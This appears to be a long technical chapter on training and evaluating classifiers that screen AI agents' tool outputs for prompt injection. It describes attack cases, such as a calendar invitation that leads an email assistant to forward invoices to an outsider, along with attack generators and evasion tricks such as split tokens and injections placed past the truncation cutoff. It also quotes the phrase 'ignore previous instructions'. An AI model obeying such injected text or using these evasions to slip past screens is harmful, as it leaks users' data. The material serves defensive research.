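AgentDrift has the most detailed labels for injections, but a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated every trace, and the traces are repetitive. An address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com, appears in 29% of the injections, and three quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. The injection nearly always arrives at the second or third step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute the repeated phrases partly to the single worked example in each of their prompts. They recommend masking the common domains and amounts, at least in testing, so that a classifier can't succeed by memorising them.

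### What to record when an agent fails

A team that already runs an agent has another source of data, which is its own failures. Suppose that the email assistant falls for the calendar invitation. The trace should hold the following:

| Field | In the failed run |
|---|---|
| Request | "What's on for Thursday?" |
| User's context | The user's address, company and contacts |
| Call 1 | List Thursday's events |
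| Output 1 and its source | Three events, two from colleagues and one from an unknown outside sender |
| Call 2 | Search the mailbox for "invoice" |
| Output 2 and its source | Four emails from known suppliers |
| Call 3 | Forward the four emails to an outside address |
| Output 3 and its source | Confirmation from the email program |
| Classifier | Version 7, score 0.31 on output 1, threshold 0.5, no alarm |
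| Outcome | The invoices left the company, and the final answer listed the meetings without mentioning them |

Published traces lack some of these fields. In AgentDrift, each step records the agent's reasoning, the tool, its arguments, the output and a label, but not who wrote the output. The dataset does include the user's contacts, which a labeller needs in order to tell a colleague's address from a stranger's.

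The classifier's version and score show what kind of failure this was. A score of 0.31 means that the classifier processed the invitation but didn't flag it. If the score were missing, the invitation might have bypassed the screen, a failure that more training data wouldn't fix. It's also best to record the outcome in stages, as in the email contest, because an injection that gets past the screen is a miss for the screen even if the agent doesn't follow it.

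### One failed run as training samples

The trace yields samples for both the screen and the action check:

| Sample | Classifier | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar output with the injection | Screen | Attack |
| Same output with only the injected instruction deleted | Screen | Harmless |
| "What's on for Thursday?" and the call that forwards the invoices | Action check | Harmful |
| "Send last month's invoices to our accountant" and a call that forwards them to the accountant | Action check | Harmless |
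| Variants of the injected output | Screen | Attack, if the instruction survives |
| A security newsletter quoting the invitation | Screen | Harmless |

The second sample should keep the stranger's agenda, the sender's address and the formatting. If the editor deleted the whole event, the classifier could learn that invitations from outside the company are attacks.

The accountant should have an outside address for a similar reason. In AgentDrift, 54% of traces with successful attacks contain a message to an outside recipient, compared with 10% of hard negatives. A classifier trained on that data could learn to block all outside email, which would make the assistant useless for much office work. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to add legitimate outside recipients to their next version.

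Variants can place the instruction in an email signature or a shared document, change the language, or ask for something other than invoices. Someone should check that each variant still contains an instruction to the agent, because a model asked to disguise an attack may remove the instruction entirely. Running the variant against the agent is a stronger check, but an attack that the agent ignores may still be worth detecting.

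Zheng and colleagues make further samples by keeping everything before the harmful call and generating two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. Here, the assistant might decline to forward the invoices, or it might summarise Thursday and warn the user about the invitation. An action check that reads tool outputs learns from these continuations that a safe call can follow an injection. A program then checks the structure of each group of traces, and a model rates whether the story is consistent and whether the marked step is the first unsafe one. Only groups that pass both checks go into the training set.

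### Finding the first compromised step

In the failed run, the assistant read the injection in output 1, began working for the attacker with call 2, and did the damage with call 3. Under Pinjari and Saint-Germain's rules, output 1 is the injection point and calls 2 and 3 are hijacked steps. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents another classifier for agent actions, instead marks the earliest action that would cause concrete harm, and doesn't count actions that merely look sensitive. Call 2 only searched the user's own mailbox, which probably wouldn't count, so the first hazardous step would be call 3.

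Before labelling, a team should decide whether a mailbox search during an attack counts as hijacked, so that the same search isn't labelled both ways. Marking it as hijacked lets a classifier stop the attack earlier, but may also cause more false alarms because assistants often search mailboxes for good reasons.

Working backwards from the damage is usually the easiest way to find the cause. The outside address in call 3 doesn't appear in the user's request or contacts. It first appears in the trace in the stranger's event description. The team can then delete the instruction and rerun the agent from just before call 2. If the assistant now answers the question and then stops in several repeat runs, the instruction was very likely the cause. If it still forwards the invoices, something else caused the failure, and labelling the invitation as the cause would be a mistake.

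Finding the step where a trace went wrong is slow when the trace is long. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite Who&When, a dataset for which experts spent about 85 hours finding the decisive error in 184 failures of multi-agent systems. The best automated method picked the right step only 14% of the time. Those were ordinary failures, though, and an injection often leaves a clearer clue, such as an unfamiliar address. For *DreamGuard*, where existing labels weren't reliable, GPT-5.1 proposed a step, two people reviewed it independently, and the team settled any disagreements. If the evidence didn't point to a particular step, the team kept the label for the whole trace but left the trace out of its timing measurements.

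### How labels go wrong

A label that is right for a whole trace can be wrong for part of it. If the assistant had ignored the invitation, some datasets would label the whole trace safe. That label is correct for the assistant's actions, but a screen trained on it would learn to treat the invitation as harmless. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore give resisted injections a separate label.

Language models can label data cheaply, but they can fail on the examples that matter most. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had written their traces to review them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives (benign traces that resemble attacks), typically because they contained suspicious content. Instead of relying on its verdicts, the researchers read 1,200 traces by hand and estimated that 99.6% of the labels were correct, but they report no measure of agreement between independent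 annotators.

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 of their model's labels and agreed with 198. However, their data came from an attack contest, where nearly everything is an attack, so a model that labelled far too much as an attack would also have scored well. Taking six votes from three models, as Chen and colleagues did, protects against mistakes that only one model makes, but not against mistakes that all three share.

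The old classifier's score should never serve as a label. In the failed run, it would mark the invitation as harmless and train the next version to repeat the error.

Some cases have no clear answer, such as a run in which the user gave the stranger some authority by asking the assistant to "deal with" Thursday's invitations. *ToolSafe* uses a middle label, "controversial", which keeps such cases separate so a team can leave them out or ask more people to judge them.

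### Removing private data

Traces from an email assistant are full of names, addresses and business secrets. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing these with placeholders that preserve the relationships, such as "user", "contact", "address inside the company" and "address outside it". If every address is replaced with the same blank, an action check can't distinguish the accountant's address from the attacker's.

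Chen and colleagues used a masking model to hide personal information, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite each page with fictional names, brands and contact details, keeping the layout and any facts the user's task required. Another model checked that no real content remained and that the page was still realistic, and people inspected about 10% of the pages. Pages that failed went back for rewriting up to three times. This stage removed 17% of the production pages, leaving 48,092. In a final review, the researchers dropped any pair whose injection contained private information about a third party.

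They left the injections unchanged, since those are what the classifier has to learn. But the attack is now original text surrounded by text that a model has rewritten, and a classifier might learn to detect the change in style, which wouldn't exist on a real page. The harmless copies don't prevent this, since they contain only rewritten text. One remedy would be to leave some harmless passages in their original wording too, provided that they contain nothing private.

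### Keeping each incident in one split

Before training, a team splits its data into a training set and a test set. All the samples from one incident should go into the same set. If the injected calendar output goes into the training set and a reworded version goes into the test set, the classifier can recognise the reworded version by the other two events or the attacker's address. The test would then overstate how well the classifier detects new attacks.

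AgentDrift shows how large this effect can be. Each simulated user has a name, a company and contacts. Because of the order in which the generation jobs ran, most users in four of the five subject areas appear in only one category of trace. Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote a simple program that looked up each test user in the training data and guessed that user's most common category. It distinguished successful attacks from everything else with 86% accuracy, without reading any of the steps in the trace. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 56%. In the email traces, where the same users appeared in every category, the program scored only 48%.

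The simplest safeguard is to give each incident an identifier before making any variants, then assign the incident and all its variants to either training or testing. An invitation that reached thirty employees counts as one incident. Chen and colleagues keep the two pages of each pair together. The email contest's records include a team number, so one team's attacks can be kept together. *StepShield* goes further and sets aside 216 traces built from incident templates not used in training.

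How the data is split between training and testing also matters. *DriftNet* (2026), a classifier trained on AgentDrift, uses different user tasks for each. This stops the classifier from memorising tasks, but wouldn't by itself stop it from recognising the simulated users.

### Why more attacks can train a weaker defence

Rewording one injection a thousand times may add very little to the training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model that learns by trial and error, earning a reward whenever its injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker task from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

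The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without doing what the attacker wanted. They tested both copies on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attack methods absent from the training data. One method used fixed text that imitates the model's chat format. The other two rewrote the injection up to about 250 times per pair. For each copy, they reported the result of the method that worked best against it. Attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection on 19 of the 40 pairs (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on the smaller one.

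He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a simpler training method in which the model imitates recorded correct actions. The table gives the share of the 40 pairs hijacked by the most successful method. The last column covers a third generator, which the researchers designed to produce more varied attacks.

| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | More varied attacks |
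|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 27.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, but the gaps outside the first row are only one or two pairs. Even the eight-pair gap in the first row would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two results were independent samples. The 40 pairs were also deliberately hard. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra attacks may not help than that they do harm.

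The researchers attribute this to the generators repeatedly using a few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that RL-Hammer could satisfy these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and placed these lists side by side as the columns of a table *X*. They then looked for a small set of basic techniques *D*, and weights Γ for combining them, that minimise

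½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is small when combinations of the basic techniques closely reproduce the descriptions. The second term penalises large weights so that each description uses only a few techniques, and α sets the strength of this penalty. For a new attack, another model rates how fully the known techniques explain it, and the rating is converted to a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

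If a generator keeps finding new techniques, its collection should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score on a set of unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising after about 50 training steps. This helps explain why PISmith's extra attacks added so little. It is less clear why they produced a weaker agent than RL-Hammer's attacks did, since RL-Hammer's score had also stopped rising.

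The third generator receives an extra reward equal to 1 minus this score whenever an attack succeeds, so it gains most from techniques it hasn't used before. Its score reached about 0.6, and its attacks produced the most resistant agent in all four settings. On Qwen3-4B, however, it also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so variety may not be the only reason for the agent's resistance.

He et al. retrained agents, not a classifier, so any lesson for classifiers is an inference. The inference is plausible, because a classifier trained on thousands of versions of "your task is complete" is unlikely to learn what other techniques look like. But a classifier has to recognise text, so varied wording may well help it more than it helps an agent.

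A team can count techniques as well as attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues support their claim of variety partly by grouping the contest emails into 500 clusters, but they grouped them by the words they contain, so one technique could appear in many clusters. For the failed run, three variants that use different techniques would probably be better than twenty paraphrases of the original invitation. One could present the forwarding as an item on the assistant's to-do list, another could claim the summary is already finished, and a third could cite an invented company policy.

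## Training the classifier

Most published classifiers that screen tool outputs are trained the same way. A team takes a small language model already trained on ordinary text and adds a layer that turns its output into one score. The team then adjusts the weights on labelled examples until attacks score high and harmless texts score low.

### From text to a score

Suppose the text is the calendar output containing the stranger's instruction. A tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. An encoder then processes all the tokens together. Unlike the agent's model, an encoder doesn't generate text, and to interpret each token it can use the words before and after it. Many injection classifiers use DeBERTa, a family of encoders from Microsoft.

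The encoder's output is a vector *h*, a list of several hundred numbers that summarises the text. The added layer converts it to a score:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* contain one number for each number in *h*. The product *w*·*h* multiplies each weight by the matching number in *h* and adds up the results, and *b* is a constant added to that sum. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, so a total of −3.9 gives a score of 0.02, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and 3.9 gives 0.98.

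Attackers can exploit the tokenizer by adding spaces inside a word, which breaks it into fragments that carry little meaning for the encoder. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, which documents two freely available classifiers, describes a modified tokenizer meant to resist this.

### The loss

Training minimises a number called the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

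*L* = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The label *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. If the classifier gives the injected calendar output a score of 0.02, it is confidently wrong, and the loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91. If it gives a score of 0.98, the loss is −ln 0.98 = 0.02, nearly 200 times smaller. The score of 0.31 in the failed run would give a loss of 1.17.

After each batch of examples, the training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An example's influence on that change depends on the derivative of *L* with respect to *w*·*h* + *b*, which is *p* − *y*. This is −0.98 for the confident error and −0.02 for the correct answer, so examples the classifier already gets right have almost no influence. Wrong labels do a lot of damage for the same reason. If someone has labelled a security newsletter as an attack, it keeps moving the weights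 in the wrong direction until the classifier has memorised it.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives full training settings for PIGuard, which was first called InjecGuard. Li and Liu trained a DeBERTa encoder in batches of 32 texts for three passes through the data, or about 7,300 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's weights, started at 0.00002 after a short warm-up. A rate this low helps preserve what the encoder learned about language in pretraining.

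Meta added a second term to the loss when it trained Prompt Guard 2. In the method that Meta adapted, a text's "energy" is strongly negative when the model's raw score for either label is very high, which tends to happen with familiar text. The extra term penalises strongly negative energy on harmless prompts, to stop the model from overfitting to the harmless texts it trained on. An overfitted model could treat any unfamiliar text as suspicious. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model detected 97.5% of attacks on Meta's private test, up from 21.2% for the previous version. Meta credits the new loss, but it also changed the tokenizer and the training data. The test contained jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well the model detects injections in tool outputs.

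### Class weights

PIGuard's main training set had 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. With plain cross-entropy, the harmless texts dominate the average loss, and the classifier leans towards low scores. A class weight *k* corrects this by making each attack count for more:

*L* = −[*k y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Setting *k* to 3.9 would give the two classes equal total weight, but the scores would no longer be probabilities. If a fraction *q* of texts of a certain kind are attacks, the score that minimises the weighted loss for those texts is *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*). When *k* is 3.9 and one in five of the texts is an attack, that score is 0.49. Adding extra copies of the attacks to the training set inflates scores in the same way. The default threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning for a classifier trained with either method.

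Weights can also keep one large source from dominating the training. If a team added every entry from the email contest at full weight, the classifier would mostly learn to detect that contest's entries.

### Cutting long outputs into windows

DeBERTa classifiers typically accept 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. Many web pages and email threads are longer. When Liu ran fifteen detectors as their documentation described, most of them, including PIGuard, cut off the excess. An attacker could get past such a classifier by putting a malicious instruction after the cutoff.

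Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, recommends splitting long texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The program then keeps the highest score. Averaging the scores would work poorly because one injected paragraph would hardly change the average of twenty segments.

When text is split into windows, an instruction that crosses a boundary may look harmless in both halves, so overlapping the windows helps. Sheltron, a small classifier built for agents, uses windows of 1,024 tokens that start 768 tokens apart. Neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, so any instruction up to that length appears whole in at least one window.

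Scoring a whole output by its highest-scoring window makes false alarms more likely on long outputs. If the false-positive rate is 1% per window and the windows are independent, a harmless output of 20 windows has an 18% chance of triggering an alarm. Windows from the same output resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but a team still needs to measure false positives on whole outputs.

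Each window needs its own label. If a long output contains one injection and every window in it is labelled "attack", most of those windows are harmless but labelled as attacks. A program can find the windows that contain the injection by comparing the output with the copy that lacks only the injected instruction.

### Encoders, generative models and activation classifiers

Encoders are the usual choice because they are fast. The two Prompt Guard 2 models are called 86M and 22M, but Liu lists them at 279 million and 71 million parameters. The smaller figures leave out the table that converts tokens to numbers, which uses memory but hardly any computation.

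| Model | Parameters | Delay per text | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 71 million | 19 ms | Meta |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 279 million | 92 ms | Meta |
| PIGuard | 184 million | 15 ms | Li and Liu |
| Llama 2 chat, with a prompt | 7 billion | 3.1 s | Li and Liu |
| GPT-4o, with a prompt | Not public | 7.9 s | Li and Liu |

Delays from different studies can't be compared directly. Li and Liu measured 15 ms for the first version of Prompt Guard, while Meta reports 92 ms for the same model. Li and Liu also found PIGuard to be about 200 times as fast as a 7-billion-parameter chat model in their own tests. The main drawback of the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model is weaker performance outside English, because its base encoder had no multilingual training.

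A generative model is slower, but it can output a reason for its verdict. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese security company Sangfor uses to screen chats for jailbreaks and harmful content. The model outputs a label, a category of harm and a short justification. It was trained to imitate justifications written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.

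The loss is still cross-entropy, applied to each token the model should write. The program can get a score by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. A written reason helps people review alarms, but it may not be what caused the verdict, since the model has learned what a plausible justification looks like.

The option that needs the least compute is a linear classifier on the agent's own activations. It uses the same formula as before, with the activations in place of *h*, and training changes only *w* and *b*. If the agent's model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, there are 4,097 values to learn. The drawback is that training doesn't adapt the activations to the task, so the classifier can use only what the agent's model already represents.

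*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) tested an activation method from *Get my drift?* (2025). The method trains a small classifier on the difference between the last-token activations before and after the tool output is added to the prompt. Averaged over eight subject areas, it flagged 20% of harmless tool outputs and missed 24% of attacks. A DeBERTa encoder trained on the same data flagged 0.6% and missed 5%. These results cover one activation method on one synthetic dataset, so they are weak evidence of how good an activation classifier could be.

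### Adding the user's request or the source

A classifier that reads only the tool output has no information about what the user asked for. Adding the request to the input doesn't guarantee that the classifier can use it. Liu tried this with Sheltron, whose input format has a slot for trusted text. The detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 20% to 9% on AgentDojo's tool outputs. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate rose from 11% to 26% on AgentDojo and from 4% to 70% on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model had probably never been trained on such inputs.

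Sheltron has documented labels for where a text came from. Labelling tool outputs as "tool result" instead of "other" reduced false positives from 29% to 11% on AgentDojo and from 86% to 4% on τ-bench. Much of that reduction came from lower scores in general, and a higher threshold would have had the same effect. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the "tool result" label reduced the detection rate on AgentDojo from 30% to 20% and raised it on τ-bench from 92% to 95%.

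### Separating instructions that fit the user's task

The team decides which instructions count as attacks when it labels the training data. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta previously had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. The stranger's plain request to forward the invoices might not meet the narrower definition. On the tool outputs of Jia and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms but missed 89% of the attacks.

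If every instruction counts as an attack, the classifier will flag a colleague's request to reply by Wednesday. Jia and colleagues therefore trained AlignSentinel to sort tool outputs into three classes. In one of their examples, the user asks for coupons for Nike shoes:

- **Non-instruction:** a list of the coupons.
- **Aligned instruction:** the same list, plus a suggestion to apply the coupons at checkout.
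- **Misaligned instruction:** a request to role-play a resale scam and look for loopholes.

Only the misaligned class counts as an attack. AlignSentinel uses attention to judge whether an instruction fits the user's request. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The model has *L* layers with *H* attention heads each, and every head gives a number for how much token *i* of the tool output draws on token *j* of the request. Each pair of tokens has a vector *z*ᵢⱼ of *L* × *H* numbers. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the study, the vector has 36 × 32 = 1,152 numbers.

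The simpler version of AlignSentinel averages these vectors over all pairs of tokens and passes the result to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each class. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct class. The other version, which was generally more accurate, passes each pair's vector through a small network before averaging, so that a few unusual pairs are less likely to be lost in the average. On average, tool outputs with misaligned instructions drew less on the user's request than other tool outputs did.

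Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o generate the data for 80 imaginary agents, ten in each subject area, and tested on agents that were not in the training set. Average error rates on tool outputs were at most 5% with each of the three language models they tried. The third class contributed little to these low error rates. The simpler version, trained with only two classes, flagged 1.3% of harmless outputs instead of 0.5%, and its miss rate was almost the same.

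A bigger concern is that this dataset hardly tests the case AlignSentinel was designed for, in which the right label depends on the user's request. The DeBERTa encoder made few errors despite reading only the tool output, so many of the attacks must be recognisable from their wording alone, as the resale scam is.

A team that wants its classifier to use the request should include training examples in which the same text is an attack under one request and harmless under another. For example, an accountant's calendar entry might ask for last month's invoices. The training data could include this entry once with the request "What's on for Thursday?" and the label "attack", and once with "Do what the accountant's invitation asks" and the label "harmless". A classifier that ignored the request would give both the same label and get one wrong.

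AlignSentinel also needs access to the model's attention values. A 2,000-token output and a 50-token request form 100,000 token pairs, which produce 115 million values in Qwen3-8B. The fast attention code on most servers never stores these values, so a team would have to change how it runs the model.

### Trigger words

Many attacks tell the model to "ignore previous instructions", and "ignore" is much rarer in ordinary text. A classifier can therefore reduce its training loss a good deal by reacting to that one word. Li and Liu found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. The encoder's attention was concentrated on "ignore".

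NotInject tests whether classifiers flag harmless text because it contains typical attack words. It has 339 harmless sentences built around these trigger words, which ranked much higher by frequency in a set of attacks than in a set of harmless texts. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the sentences, and ProtectAI's classifier flagged 43%.

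PIGuard's training is designed to find and remove these reactions. After a first round of training, a program feeds every token in the vocabulary to the classifier, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that triggers an alarm reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of one to three of these tokens. Li and Liu add the texts to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

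| Training | False-positive rate on NotInject | Detection rate on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| Adding 435 samples in rarer formats, such as tables and log files | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Also adding the 1,000 harmless texts, continuing from the trained model | 31.9% | 74.8% |
| Also adding the 1,000 harmless texts, training from the beginning | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The new texts made up just over 1% of the data, but they cut false positives by almost two thirds without reducing detection. Continuing to train the already trained model was far less effective, perhaps because a short extra round can't undo a shortcut the model learned early. A more general technique for discouraging such shortcuts reduced false positives about as much, to 13.3%, but lowered detection to 65.5%.

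NotInject probably overstates how well PIGuard performs, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the 1,000 training texts, and each one had to be a harmless text containing one to three suspicious words. The training texts therefore resemble the test sentences much more closely than real tool outputs do.

Formatting can also trigger false positives, and checking single tokens won't reveal this. Liu found that PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool output that only confirmed a password change. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 7%, and it detected about as many attacks as before. A team can look for such triggers by running the classifier on many of its own agent's harmless outputs. It can then add the flagged outputs to the training data, labeled as harmless.

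### Training against an attacker who searches

So far the attacks have stayed the same throughout training. In adversarial training, a program looks for attacks that the current classifier misses, and the classifier trains on those. The goal is to find weights θ that do well even against the worst version of each attack:

min over θ of { average of *L*(*x*, 0) over harmless texts *x* + average of [max over *a*′ of *L*(*a*′, 1)] over attacks *a* }

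Here *a*′ ranges over the versions of attack *a* that the search may try. Nobody can solve this exactly, so in practice the program alternates between searching for attacks with the classifier fixed and training the classifier with the attacks fixed.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to detect injected instructions. A program asks the model to repeat a secret key, such as a random string of seven letters, and to ignore the text that follows. The text passes if the model repeats the key. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the program raises an alarm. Ordinary language models resist some injections, which then pass as harmless. *DataSentinel* therefore trains the model to be more likely to follow injected instructions.

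The simulated attacker places a short string *z* between a harmless text and an injected command. If *x*ᶻ is the combined text, the search looks for the *z* that maximises

−ℓ(*k*, *G*(*q*‖*x*ᶻ)) − α ℓ(*r*, *F*(*s*‖*x*ᶻ))

*G* is the detecting model, and *q* is its instruction to repeat the key *k*. *F* is the model that does the user's work, *s* is its instruction, and *r* is the answer the attacker wants. The function ℓ is the cross-entropy for a particular answer, so it is small when the model is likely to give that answer. The first term rewards evading the detector, and the second rewards hijacking *F*. Without the second term, the search could evade the detector by garbling the injection until it no longer worked. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

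The detector's training then minimises

−average of ℓ(*k*, *G*(*q*‖*x*ᶻ)) + β × average of ℓ(*k*, *G*(*q*‖*x*))

where *x* is a harmless text. This makes the model less likely to repeat the key when the text contains an injection, and more likely to repeat it when the text is harmless. The constant β works like a class weight.

Three rounds of training were enough. In each round, the program improved *z* ten times, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap in, and then trained the detector for 500 steps. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent. Each check took 1.6 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter model, which was almost as accurate.

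To test whether the search mattered, Liu and colleagues trained a second detector on a fixed attack that just appended the command to the text. They then optimised injections against each detector separately. On average over six kinds of user task, such as summarising and spam detection, the detector trained with the search missed 2% of the injections, the one trained on the fixed attack missed 28%, and an untrained model missed 33%. Training on the fixed attack therefore helped very little against these injections.

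The comparison somewhat overstates the case, because appending a command is about the simplest possible attack. A large, varied fixed set might have done much better.

On a seventh task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, even the detector trained with the search missed 87% of attacks. The attacker also wanted a review classified, so the attack could work through misleading data, without a new instruction for the detector to find. DataSentinel can also mistake legitimate instructions for attacks. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it flagged nearly half of the harmless tool outputs in two of the eight subject areas, but 6% or less in the others.

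Searching for attacks doesn't make up for a narrow set of harmless training examples. Liu and colleagues also ran their search against an ordinary classifier that labels text "contaminated" or "clean". Its harmless training texts were all news items, and its false-positive rate ranged from 30% to 72%, depending on the task.

### What a fixed list of attacks can teach

When a classifier trains on a fixed list of attacks, its loss falls as it learns them, and then it has little left to learn. This happened quickly in *CoDeL* (2026), which trains a defence for agents over ten rounds. When the attacks came from AgentDojo's fixed set, attack success fell from 40% to 4.5% within three rounds, then gradually to zero. When the attacker also learned, attack success fell more slowly, from 29% to 3%.

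Each figure measures success against the attacks used in that training run, so the zero is not a better result than the 3%. When the researchers froze the defence and let only the attacker learn, attack success rose from 27% to 66%. A low loss on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could find by searching.

A search finds only the kinds of attack it can produce. DataSentinel's search changes the string before the injected command but not the command itself, and the final string was gibberish. For the calendar assistant, a team would also want attacks in plausible English that use different techniques. A language model can write these, though the generators that He and colleagues studied kept reusing a few techniques.

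An ordinary encoder can be trained the same way. In each round, a language model rewrites the stranger's invitation many times, and the program keeps the versions that score below the threshold and still make the assistant forward the invoices. The program adds these to the training data, along with copies that have the instruction removed.

Attacks from earlier rounds should stay in the training data, because a classifier trained only on the newest attacks may lose the ability to detect the old ones. *CoER* (2026), another method that trains attacker and defender together, trains the defender against both earlier attackers and the current one.

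## Setting the alarm threshold

After training a classifier, the team has to choose its threshold. Even a false-positive rate of 1% can make the classifier unusable, because a single task can involve dozens of tool outputs, and harmless ones vastly outnumber attacks.

### How many alarms are real

The best classifier in Liu's comparison, Horizon-Labs, detected 82% of the injections in AgentDojo at a false-positive rate of 1%. If an assistant read 100,000 tool outputs, 100 of which contained an attack, a classifier with those rates would raise 82 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real.

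If a fraction *q* of outputs are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real attacks depends far more on the false-positive rate *f* than on the detection rate *d*. In this example, perfect detection would raise the share to only 9%, while cutting *f* to 0.1% without changing *d* would raise it to 45%.

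Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected security staff who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. For the same reason, burglar alarms are easiest to defeat in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms.

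The rate of one attack per 1,000 outputs is an assumption, and the true rate may be much lower. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that rate, Horizon-Labs would raise about 1,500 false alarms for every real one. The search probably missed many injections because it looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Attacks may also be more common in a mailbox, where a stranger can target a particular person. A team that doesn't know its rate can repeat the calculation with several assumed rates.

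### How many tasks get stopped

If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with *n* harmless outputs would be

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false-positive rate of 1% and 30 outputs, this is 26%. With 100 outputs, it is 63%.

Liu measured the real figure on simulated tasks that contained no attacks, counting a task as stopped if the classifier flagged any of its outputs. The average task had about 3.5 outputs in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench. The table compares the results with the formula's values when *n* is set to those averages.

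| Classifier and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

The first measured figure is within sampling error of the formula, but the other three are clearly lower, probably because errors cluster. A classifier that reacts to one tool's format will flag that tool repeatedly, so some tasks get several false alarms and others get none. A task with three false alarms still counts as one stopped task. Tasks also differ in length, which lowers the figure even when errors are independent.

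Clustering reduces the number of stopped tasks, but it is worse for the users it affects. PIGuard flags the message confirming a password change, so a user who wants to change a password would probably be stopped on every attempt. But fixing the classifier's reaction to one tool could allow many tasks to continue.

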